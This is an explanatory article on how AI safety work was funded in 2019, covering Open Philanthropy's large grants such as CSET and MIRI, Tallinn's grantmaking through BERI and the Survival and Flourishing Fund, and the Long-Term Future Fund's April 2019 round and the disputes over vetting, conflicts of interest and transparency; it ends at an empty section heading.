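# Funding for AI safety in 2019: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

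## Who paid for AI safety work in 2019

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In 2019 it was a small field. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI funded their own safety teams, but the nonprofit institutes and independent researchers who did much of the remaining work relied on donations. A large share of those donations came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Smaller donors contributed through a pooled fund.

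The technical core of the field was alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The traditional argument for worrying about it is that a system acting in the world to achieve a goal will search hard for ways to achieve it, that a hard search tends to find extreme outcomes, and that ordinary engineering may be unable to handle them. Even specialists had trouble saying what the subject included. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* concentrated on work that offered some conceptual insight and barely covered interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool one), although both were relevant. Funders took a broader view and paid for alignment research, AI policy and forecasting. They also spent a good deal on work with little obvious connection to AI, such as reasoning workshops, career advice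 and online forums, partly because they thought the field was short of capable people.

Research on making advanced AI safe had no obvious customer, since the systems did not yet exist. It drew donors from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists cared about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If future people count as much as present ones, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is very valuable, because so many people could live later. Effective altruists also look for problems that few others are working on, and in 2019 the safety of advanced AI seemed to be one.

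The argument for funding AI safety rests on a forecast about when transformative AI will arrive, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was making grants before it had finished writing up its case for that forecast. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, by Holden Karnofsky, lists a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036 among the organisation's debatable views. Three internal papers on whether such AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades were still in draft.

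### The donors and their routes

Moskovitz and Tuna gave through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which Karnofsky then ran. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm that would consider any kind of giving opportunity, and Good Ventures became its partner. The two halves of GiveWell diverged, and Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that the new body looked for important, neglected and tractable causes, often chosen for their upside and with "comfort with debatable judgment calls". AI safety fitted that description much better than it fitted GiveWell's requirement of strong evidence.

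After June 2017, Open Philanthropy was a limited liability company whose staff investigated applicants and recommended grants. The grants were then paid by Good Ventures or by a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Karnofsky explained that a company could spend staff time on investments and on recipients that were not charities more easily than a private foundation could, and that this flexibility was worth more than the lost tax deduction on running costs. Moskovitz and Tuna both sat on the company's board. As of 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures had no employees and relied on the company's staff for research and recommendations.

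AI safety received only part of this money. According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy recommended more than $200 million in grants across all causes in 2019, including criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and GiveWell's top charities. *Latest EA Updates for April 2019* (2019), a newsletter, reported almost $120 million in the first months of the year, including large sums for viral diagnostics and reproductive biology. The AI grants ranged from fellowships for doctoral students to a new policy centre at Georgetown University. In November a second donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, agreed to let Open Philanthropy's staff allocate about $5 million a year of his money for work on the long-term future.

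Tallinn gave some money directly and much of it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a public charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch founded in 2017. BERI mainly helped university research groups with practical matters, such as hiring engineers when the university could not easily do so. It also ran a grants programme. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Tallinn put about $5 million into it in December 2017. Most of the grants in Rice's list went to organisations, but BERI also opened a round for individuals whose projects needed little oversight.

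In August 2019, BERI announced that other teams would take over Tallinn's grants to organisations, with Critch overseeing the change (Milan Griffes, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, Effective Altruism Forum, 2019). By September a successor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was taking applications. It started with roughly $2 million from Tallinn, passed on through BERI, and kept its money in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists an Open Philanthropy account at the same foundation. Because the new fund used a charity's account, it could pay only charities in 2019, so people working alone and projects without charitable status had to find a charity willing to host them.

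Other donors could give through EA Funds, a service of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). A donor chose a cause and paid into its fund, and a small team of part-time volunteer fund managers decided where the money should go. CEA then checked that each grant was legally charitable and practically possible before paying it. In April 2019, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which covered AI safety, recommended a little over $900,000 in grants. The fund had small donors, but it also received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 after applications had been open for about a month, and the managers reopened them for another two weeks.

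These channels were connected. Open Philanthropy supported CEA, which ran the fund for smaller donors. It also supported BERI, the channel Tallinn used. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* records $250,000 in January 2019 for engineers to work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The channels also funded some of the same organisations. MIRI (2019), a research institute, announced about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and $600,000 from BERI in the same post, and called both among its largest funders of recent years. If two or three assessors lost confidence in an organisation, it would have had few other funders to approach.

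### The recurring recipients

A short list of organisations turns up again and again in the grant records of these years:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did mathematical research on how very capable artificial agents would reason and make decisions.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on clearer thinking, partly to steer promising people towards work on existential risk.
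- Ought, a nonprofit, tried to turn ideas from alignment research into working applications.
- AI Impacts studied when advanced AI might arrive and what its arrival might be like.
- 80,000 Hours gave career advice to people who wanted their work to do as much good as possible.
- LessWrong was an online forum on reasoning and AI, where much of the field's informal discussion took place.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, researched extinction-level dangers from several sources, AI among them.
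- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, covered similar ground.

An organization's size was a poor guide to its output. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the field for donors each year, judged in an earlier review that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had been notably productive on about a tenth of its Cambridge counterpart's budget. The same review called MIRI's work a long-shot bet on one view of the strategic situation, and basically irreplaceable if that view was right. Donors could not compare the two organizations by counting papers, because they also had to judge that view themselves or trust someone who had.

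The field was so small that people who knew enough to judge a project often had ties to the applicants. Critch, who ran BERI, had co-founded CFAR and worked as a research fellow at MIRI. Rice's timeline shows that BERI gave CFAR $900,000 in December 2017 and January 2018, mostly for a permanent venue, and gave MIRI $100,000 in December 2017. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, worked on LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR. Such ties provided useful evidence about applicants' competence, but they made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a grant was well informed or a favour.

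### Few assessors, a lot of money

In March 2019 an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA is vetting-constrained*, said that the movement had billions of dollars and plenty of people looking for work in it. The writer guessed that at least 10 to 20 early-stage organisations could have used both but were not getting funded. Grantmakers, who decide where a funder's money goes, may have looked at these projects and found them too weak, but the writer suspected that more often they had no time to look. Vetting, or checking an applicant's competence and plan before making a grant, takes hours, and a grantmaker short of time can safely reject a newcomer or back an established applicant.

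The evidence was anecdotal but telling. One new project's team learned after an interview that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and relied on references instead. Another team approached at least four grantmakers, three of whom deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer. The writer initially stayed anonymous because criticising potential funders could put associated projects at risk.

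Grantmakers who replied only partly agreed with the diagnosis. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought vetting was roughly the right area but not quite the bottleneck. Zabel wrote that the easy grants were gone and that each further one took more effort, such as advising an inexperienced team or persuading it to change its focus. Zabel also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world, for reasons that were hard to put into words. Denise Melchin, who managed the EA fund for community-building projects, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare, but warned that other areas were different. A third commenter thought the shortage was of senior experts, whom grantmakers had to consult on any ambitious proposal about AI and whose time was already taken. Someone countered that venture capitalists rarely lead the fields they invest in and still judge founders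 well enough. That comparison is weaker for alignment theory, because venture capitalists eventually see sales figures and funders of alignment theory have no equivalent.

Habryka gave figures for the shortage the following month, in a forum thread about the Long-Term Future Fund's latest grants. A commenter had suggested that granting nearly $1 million should take two people a month of full-time work. Habryka agreed that the movement badly needed more assessors, but said other funders were stretched even further. The figures below are his guesses, except for the last column, which is simple division.

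| Funder | Staff assessing grants | Grants per year | Grants per assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 15 to 20 | at least $100 million | $5 million to $7 million |
| BERI | about 2 | about $5 million | $2.5 million |
| GiveWell | about 10 | about $20 million | $2 million |

Habryka was defending his own fund, so his comparison calls for some caution. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* supports the Open Philanthropy total, reporting well over $100 million for 2018, plus some $70 million for GiveWell's charities. The head counts are harder to check. The figures also cover every cause, so they don't show how many people at Open Philanthropy could judge an alignment proposal, though the number was presumably much smaller than 15. Dollars per assessor is also a crude measure of how carefully grants were assessed. Open Philanthropy's 311 grants in 2019 averaged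 more than $600,000 each, and a large grant to a known university need not take ten times as long to assess as a small one to a stranger.

Someone in the same thread objected to the BERI figure, saying that BERI was little more than two years old and its grantmaking had been too uneven to have reached a steady yearly rate. Rice's timeline supports this, showing that BERI gave CFAR $800,000 in January 2018 and gave an academic symposium $5,000 a month or two later. Habryka accepted the point but expected the ratio of money to staff to hold or rise a little. He thought older and larger organisations generally give away less per employee because coordinating people is hard. GiveWell fits that pattern in his own table, but Open Philanthropy, by far the biggest of the three, had the highest ratio.

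Hiring might eventually ease the shortage, but somebody had to choose the grants in 2019. Open Philanthropy had written that top-down decisions are a particular problem in philanthropy because wealthy donors often have little background in the causes they support and no quick way to measure whether a grant is going well. It therefore employed specialists and gave their judgment considerable weight. EA Funds relied on volunteers with other jobs in the field, and Tallinn's new fund was about to try the S-process, a formula for combining several people's valuations.

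Publishing the reasons for a grant could let outsiders catch mistakes, but it could also make people less candid. When Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017, it promised to keep publishing its reasoning and reservations about many grants. Two years later it was keeping its studies of past grants internal, because many drew on frank conversations with grantees. Habryka did nearly the opposite in the spring of 2019, when he described his doubts about named applicants on a public forum. The funders disagreed about whose judgement should decide grants that nobody could properly measure, and about how much of the reasoning to share with applicants and other donors.

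## Open Philanthropy's large grants to institutions

Open Philanthropy paid staff to investigate possible grantees, then gave the chosen institutions enough money to plan years ahead. A university policy centre, for example, can hardly begin without such funding, because it has to recruit senior people who already have good jobs, and few of them would leave for a one-year grant. In 2019 no other funder of AI safety could have paid for such a centre. The $55 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for one that January was about 11 times what Habryka guessed BERI gave away in a year, and about 60 times the Long-Term Future Fund's April round. A thorough investigation is also easier to justify for a grant that large, because two months of a staff member's time adds very little to the cost of a $55 million grant but could cost as much as a $20,000 grant.

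### The Georgetown think tank

The money went to Georgetown University over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would give the US government, news outlets and others nonpartisan analysis of what new technologies meant for security, starting with AI. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. His public announcement, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019), is two short paragraphs long. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in a longer page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which Muehlhauser reviewed but did not write.

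Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands to fund or regulate AI. Governments' choices could greatly affect AI's benefits and risks, but nobody could foresee the details in 2019, so it made sense to have good advisers in place early. Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials cared too much about having better technology than their rivals. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, which argued that superiority does not prevent accidents or dangers that emerge from a whole system, such as an arms race. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about the report, so the report was not much of an outside check on its thinking.

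Open Philanthropy funded CSET in large part because of its founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and sat on a commission on AI that Congress had created. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Officials were likely to listen to someone with his career, and a funder worried about AI accidents could expect him to share that worry. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and kept those conversations private. The founding team also included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

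Open Philanthropy listed its doubts on the same page. It worried that useful advice might not yet be possible because so little was known about advanced AI, and that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and prompting regulation too early. It would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, and it thought any new organisation was likely to meet unforeseen problems. It still called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

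Unlike the other risks, early regulation could leave the world worse off instead of just wasting the money. Muehlhauser later used a calculation in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* to show why this matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Muehlhauser wrote that this doubt about whether success would help or hurt came up more often in AI governance than in technical alignment work. The CSET page gives no probabilities, so an outsider cannot tell how heavily Open Philanthropy weighed the risk of early regulation.

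### Reports, citations and influence

Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to CSET in 2021. The first was $8 million in January, when Matheny still led the centre. The second was $38.92 million over three years in August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, which brought the three grants to about $102 million. By the time CSET announced the new money, Dewey Murdick had replaced Matheny as director. Matheny's departure, within three years, was one of the risks Open Philanthropy had named, but it evidently decided that the centre could manage without its founder.

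In that 2021 announcement, CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports and over $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. Murdick credited the form of the funding with letting researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. His account is some evidence in favor of large, long-term grants, though he was a director thanking the main donor.

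Staff and reports are outputs, and they don't show whether CSET influenced policy. As evidence that it did, CSET pointed to citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI, and to former staff working at the National Security Council and in Congress. A citation shows that somebody found a report useful, but the policy might have been the same without it. The commission's citations are weaker evidence still, since Matheny was one of its members. The former staff are better evidence, because preparing people for policy jobs was one of the centre's stated goals, but people with their backgrounds might have reached government anyway.

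In his review of 2019, Karnofsky saw hints of impact from Open Philanthropy's work in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where it had been giving for longer and sought nearer-term results. He did not say the same of AI, and the organisation still lacked a repeatable method for checking whether its grants had made a difference.

Toner succeeded Murdick as CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) described testimony to committees of both houses of Congress and a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military. In September 2026 it published *Creating ATLAS*, a report on linking scientific papers to patents. Its largest donors in 2025 were Craig Falls and Google.org, which each gave $1 million or more. Apple and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave smaller sums. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving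 is on the donor list, but the list covers only gifts made that year, and the earlier grants were meant to last into 2025. CSET says that it works independently of its funders' views, and those funders now include companies with a direct interest in its subject.

The centre's direction also matters in judging whether the grant achieved its aim. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to think less about superiority and more about accidents and arms races. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and it said its research had informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. It also ran a workshop on the automation of AI research, which is much closer to Open Philanthropy's original concern. Work on competition with China can make policy more careful or intensify the race, so even clear proof that CSET had influenced policy would not answer Muehlhauser's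 question about benefit and harm.

### Open Philanthropy's reach in Washington

CSET was one part of Open Philanthropy's growing presence in Washington. Politico published a long criticism of that presence in October 2023, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, and a fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest, and feared that attention to long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

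Defenders of the fellowships replied that the program was nonpartisan, and the four senators were two Democrats and two Republicans. A 1970 law explicitly lets nonprofits pay for such placements. The sums were also small by Washington standards. The 2022 cohort, which also covered biosecurity, cost about $2.9 million, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Lazzaro reports that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year.

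Money is a poor measure here, though, because a fellow in a senator's office may help write the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Placing fellows with both parties does not answer that objection. Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2019 also gives some support to the critics' point about delaying regulation, because it had feared that heavy regulation of AI would come too early.

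The wider worry was that many voices in the debate shared a funder. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's total spending on harms from future AI at more than $330 million and traced its money to several groups active in the capital. She thought lawmakers needed to hear from people outside that circle. Carefully investigating each grantee would not catch this problem with the large-grant approach. Even if every grant were sound, officials could still hear much the same view from several organisations that appear to be independent.

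### A committee vote for MIRI

Open Philanthropy chose the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI, the Berkeley institute for mathematical alignment research, in a different way. It had doubted MIRI for years. When it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had strong reservations because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. In 2017 it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. By 2019 MIRI was keeping most of its new research private, which must have made the work even harder to judge.

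In February 2019, Open Philanthropy supplemented its 2017 grant to MIRI by recommending $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes money added in November. The grant was for general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy based the amount on the "aggregated judgments" of a new body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains the procedure. The members were staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read material that the grantees submitted, met to discuss it, and considered how much more money each grantee could use well. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the results. With *n* members, if member *i* would give organisation *j* the amount *x*ᵢⱼ, the grant to *j*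 is

*g*ⱼ = (*x*₁ⱼ + *x*₂ⱼ + … + *x*ₙⱼ) / *n*

Each member's amounts add up to the budget, so the averages do too and need no adjustment. Averaging also gives weight to minority views. If three members would give an organisation $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, it receives $3 million, although two of the three wanted to give no more than $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement, which suits a funder looking for a few very large successes.

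Open Philanthropy investigated whether one team, CSET, deserved a very large sum, and produced an argument that outsiders could read and dispute. It did not publicly compare CSET with other uses of $55 million. The committee compared grantees directly, since money given to MIRI could not go to another organisation or be saved. The weakness of this method was that the final figure was an average, with no single argument behind it. One member might have admired MIRI's research while another thought it was probably wrong but worth funding as insurance, and the figure would look the same.

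Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had struggled to find the right size for these grants and felt it was not giving the grantees as much vetting and oversight as it should. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had done so was therefore relying on less scrutiny than the size of the grant suggested. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records that the committee set the amount of MIRI's next grant, $6,243,750 in February 2020. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and handed its work to its own teams.

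### The other AI grants of 2019

Most of the remaining money went to universities or to people working with them. The doctoral fellowships were the most competitive awards. Open Philanthropy chose eight machine learning researchers from more than 175 applicants, partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, and the fellowships cost about $290,000 each on average. Open Philanthropy's grants database also lists $1 million for Ought in November. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a December award to the University of California, Berkeley. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, this award let Jacob Steinhardt pay students to work on robustness and on how machines might learn people's values. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes further support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI),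 Berkeley's alignment research group.

| Grant | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | $55,000,000 | 5 years |
| MIRI, general support | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| Fellowships for eight doctoral students | about $2,325,000 | 5 years |
| UC Berkeley, Steinhardt's research | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| Ought, general support | $1,000,000 | – |
| BERI, collaboration with CHAI | $705,000 | 2 years |
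| BERI, engineers for CHAI | $250,000 | – |
| UC Berkeley, CHAI | $200,000 | – |
| **Total** | **about $63.2 million** | |

CSET accounts for 87% of the total. The database counts each multi-year grant in full in the year of the award, which makes the 2019 total look unusually large. If each grant is spread evenly over its term, and those without a listed term count as one-year grants, the yearly figure is about $15 million and CSET's share is just under three quarters. Karnofsky included CSET in the review of 2018, and counting it in that year would leave about $8.2 million for 2019. The total also excludes a $4.8 million grant to the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy filed under a different heading although some of their work steered people towards AI safety.

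### Short explanations for large sums

The complaint that Open Philanthropy said too little about its large grants is much more justified for some than for others. It published a substantive argument for the CSET grant, including reservations that later readers could check against events. For MIRI, it published a few sentences, referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and attributed the amount to the committee. Readers could not find out why MIRI should get $2.65 million instead of $1 million or $5 million. That April, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote far more about much smaller grants.

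Open Philanthropy withheld information mainly to encourage candour, and it kept its studies of past grants internal for the same reason. Matheny's referees also spoke in confidence. People asked to assess a colleague or a possible employer will say more in private. Grantees also reviewed the pages about themselves before publication, which would have discouraged blunt criticism even where Open Philanthropy was willing to print it.

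Confidentiality is a better explanation for why Open Philanthropy left out quotations and names than for why it gave no reasons for the size of MIRI's grant. It could have published the range of the committee's votes without repeating anything a grantee had said in confidence. A wide range would have shown other donors that the experts disagreed. Publishing it might also have hurt MIRI's fundraising or made committee members vote more cautiously the next time.

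## The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants and the dispute of April 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants than Open Philanthropy, mostly to individuals. The median recommendation in its April 2019 round was $30,000, and the money that launched CSET would have paid for more than 1,800 grants of that size. Applicants who wanted a few months' pay to try out an idea rarely had an institution or a long record to investigate, so the fund's managers had to judge the person. The managers published their reasons, including their doubts, and received more than 180 comments.

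### New managers

Until late 2018 Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone. Donors complained that he paid out money rarely, explained little and favoured established organisations that Open Philanthropy could support anyway. CEA replaced him with five volunteers: Oliver Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Matt Fallshaw and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. According to Habryka, the five were chosen to have different networks. He was the only one living full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field worked.

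The new team wanted to reach people whom larger funders would overlook. Habryka argued that any single grantmaker will miss many good opportunities, so several should look at the same applicants independently and warn each other about possible harms. He also thought donors' money was better spent on small, early projects than on adding to the budgets of the field's largest organisations. The fund told donors that it looked for early-stage work without a strong track record, and that this was the main reason they might prefer to donate elsewhere.

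### The April round

Almost 100 people and organisations applied. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced 23 recommendations worth $923,150, and the unexpected gift of about $715,000 equalled more than three quarters of that sum. It recommended a total of $250,000 for CFAR, MIRI and Ought. The other 20 recommendations were for individuals and small projects. They included $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos about alignment, $25,000 for the AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research, and $167,000 in total for three forecasting projects. Some recommendations had little to do with AI, such as $26,250 for a meeting on biological risks.

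The managers tried two ways of voting. At first, each manager and adviser scored applications from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then discussed every application that at least one of them liked, interviewed some applicants, contacted referees and revised their scores. Nearly every successful application had two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. Some managers thought this system favoured proposals that everyone found vaguely good but nobody was excited about.

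Partway through the review, the fund's managers switched to individual budgets. Each manager could propose grants worth 15% of the available money, and these were approved largely on that manager's judgement unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also drew up a longer list worth 45% of the money, and the team added grants from these lists until the money ran out. The five managers could in principle decide 75% of the round's funding individually.

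The fund's budget system gave a single assessor who favoured a grant far more power than the averaging used by Open Philanthropy's committee. Suppose one of five assessors wants to give an applicant $30,000 and the others would give nothing. Averaging produces a grant of $6,000, which may be too little to be useful. Under the budget system, the applicant could receive the full $30,000, provided nobody felt strongly enough to veto it. The change made little difference that April, adding one grant and removing another, so the round is weak evidence that discretion leads to bolder choices.

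### Backing a person while doubting the research

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching, asked for money so that he could spend more time on alignment. His research concerned impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. For instance, an AI told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and stop. Turner's method penalised a system for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

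Habryka recommended $30,000 although he thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems. He admired how Turner worked. Turner had taught himself the relevant mathematics, reviewed the textbooks in public, tackled open problems before he felt fully prepared, and sought criticism early. He had also begun collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of this approach to research rather than of the topic.

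The grant also depended on the merits of the research, which Habryka lacked the time to judge himself. He deferred to other alignment researchers he trusted, who were excited about impact measures. Without their support, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, because he worried that it might draw attention away from better ideas.

### Fan fiction for olympiad contestants

The managers also recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give contestants at two mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. This is a long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. The plan was to give about 650 contestants a multi-volume set costing up to $43.

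A critic whom others addressed as Morgan argued that the grant did not meet effective altruism's own standard of evidence. Morgan said that books about effective altruism would be a cheaper and more relevant way to recruit olympiad contestants, and that a link to a talk would be free. Morgan also argued that the contestants did not need to be taught reasoning because they already reasoned well. Morgan objected that Habryka did not know Yagudin or his team, and said that newcomers who saw the grant would lose faith in the movement.

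Habryka replied that trying to recruit teenagers would be wrong, and that he wanted to help very able young people think more clearly about the long-term future. A defender added that mathematical skill does not guarantee good judgement about important questions. The choice of book was also partly practical. Some of the olympiads' organisers had read it and were glad to offer it as a prize, and Yagudin doubted they would have accepted a book about effective altruism. He had promised them nothing before finding a sponsor.

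These replies defend the choice of book better than they address the lack of evidence. Habryka's main evidence was that many of the community's most valued members, including some of the fund's grantees and managers, had joined after reading the story. But he could not count the readers who disliked it or did nothing afterward, because they would not have been in the community. He acknowledged that his ignorance of the team was the weakest part of the case. The fund could have learned something by giving out the book at one olympiad and surveying the contestants later, but Habryka said the managers had little time to follow up on any grant.

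### Strangers and friends

Habryka rejected some plausible plans because he could not assess the applicant in the time available. He acknowledged that this probably explained why so many successful applicants already had some contact with the team. A commenter thought knowing a grantmaker should not matter so much. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up. He gave a lot of weight to recommendations from people he trusted and to good judgement shown in public, including on online forums.

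Another commenter said the fund should not appoint managers who lacked time to vet strangers. Habryka estimated that a proper check took at least five extra hours and often ten, and he expected the average grant to do harm without one. He put the total for 100 applications at 250 to 500 hours, but five to ten hours each comes to 500 to 1,000. The lower range fits the 50 or so applications he thought would survive a first sift, but he then halved the workload again to account for the sift, arriving at about two full-time people for a month. At 160 hours a month, checking 50 applications would occupy between one and a half and three people, so his staffing figure is plausible, if a little low.

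The fund could have afforded the extra vetting. One commenter calculated that Habryka's estimates implied a rate of about $85 an hour for CEA's staff time. At that rate, 1,000 hours would have cost $85,000, or 9% of the round. Another commenter proposed spending about 5% of the fund's money on staff, which would have paid for about 540 hours. Habryka's stronger objection was that hardly anyone with a record of good judgement in this field was free to take the work. He was open to hiring a part-time assistant for interviews and background research, but wasn't sure who would manage that person.

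Zhu's grants show how much personal contact could matter. In April he recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, citing their promising ideas and how much he learned from talking to them. One had founded a company with him. Researchers at MIRI were to assess all three, which provided some outside scrutiny. In the next round Zhu disclosed that one grantee was living with him, that a friend and former housemate ran another project, and that a third grantee was a friend from university. Those grants totalled $53,000, about 13% of the round.

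According to the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), a manager with a possible conflict of interest described it in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Donors could take into account any ties the managers disclosed, but disclosure did not help an equally capable applicant whom none of the managers had met.

### CFAR and support between jobs

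Habryka had serious doubts about the largest grant, $150,000 for CFAR. Most of CFAR's early staff had left, and the remaining staff seemed to have lost enthusiasm for the introductory workshops he valued most. He still thought CFAR had done a lot of good. It had skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its own mishandling of a community dispute, and without a grant it might have had to lay off staff.

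Commenters asked why Habryka did not give CFAR less, or attach conditions to the grant. He replied that an outsider rarely knows enough to set sensible conditions, and that a grantee under conditions has reason to do the minimum and hide its problems. He preferred to give unrestricted money and explain what would change his mind about giving more. The size of the grant reflected CFAR's immediate need. He was far more enthusiastic about MIRI but recommended only $50,000 for it because it was already well funded.

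This was a reasonable case for keeping CFAR open for a few months, but Habryka was poorly placed to make it because he was technically a CFAR employee, owing to the administrative support that LessWrong received. He disclosed this and said it did not stop him criticising CFAR, though working one floor away made him slightly more reluctant to criticise individuals. By August he had talked further with CFAR and supported giving it another $150,000, which a different funder provided instead.

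A smaller recommendation, $20,000 for someone who had recently left a job in the community, raised the question of whether the fund should support people between jobs. Habryka argued that effective altruist organisations paid staff too little to build savings, so people who left had to take the first available income instead of finding the work they did best. He would not have renewed the grant without a promising new project. A critic replied that an applicant should have more results to show after two years in the field, and that Bay Area insiders had a history of getting money too easily.

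Both arguments have merit, but paying selected individuals is a haphazard way to make up for low salaries, because it helps the people who know they can apply and whom the managers already trust. One commenter suggested a shared safety net such as the EA Hotel, which housed people in Blackpool for about $7,500 a year each. Open Philanthropy and other large funders could also have reduced the need for such grants by funding better salaries.

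### The price of openness

Some readers thought the criticism was becoming harmful. One warned that making Habryka defend 14 detailed write-ups, sometimes against rude comments, would discourage such reports. Others feared that capable people would refuse to become grantmakers, or would stop explaining their decisions. A prospective applicant disagreed, saying that people with this much influence needed all the criticism they could get.

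Habryka wanted commenters to raise objections before they had fully worked them out, and said afterwards that he was happy with the discussion. The discussion also corrected at least one mistake. Habryka had published his reasons for not yet funding the EA Hotel, one of which was that its organisers had courted the press. The hotel's founder replied that journalists had arrived uninvited and that he had since turned down about 20 requests. Habryka accepted that his point was mostly false. If he had kept the complaint private, it could have counted against the hotel in later rounds.

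He wrote at similar length in August despite the comments, but the writing took time from other things. He said he might write less in the following round and spend more time finding out what past grantees had done.

### The two grants that CEA did not pay

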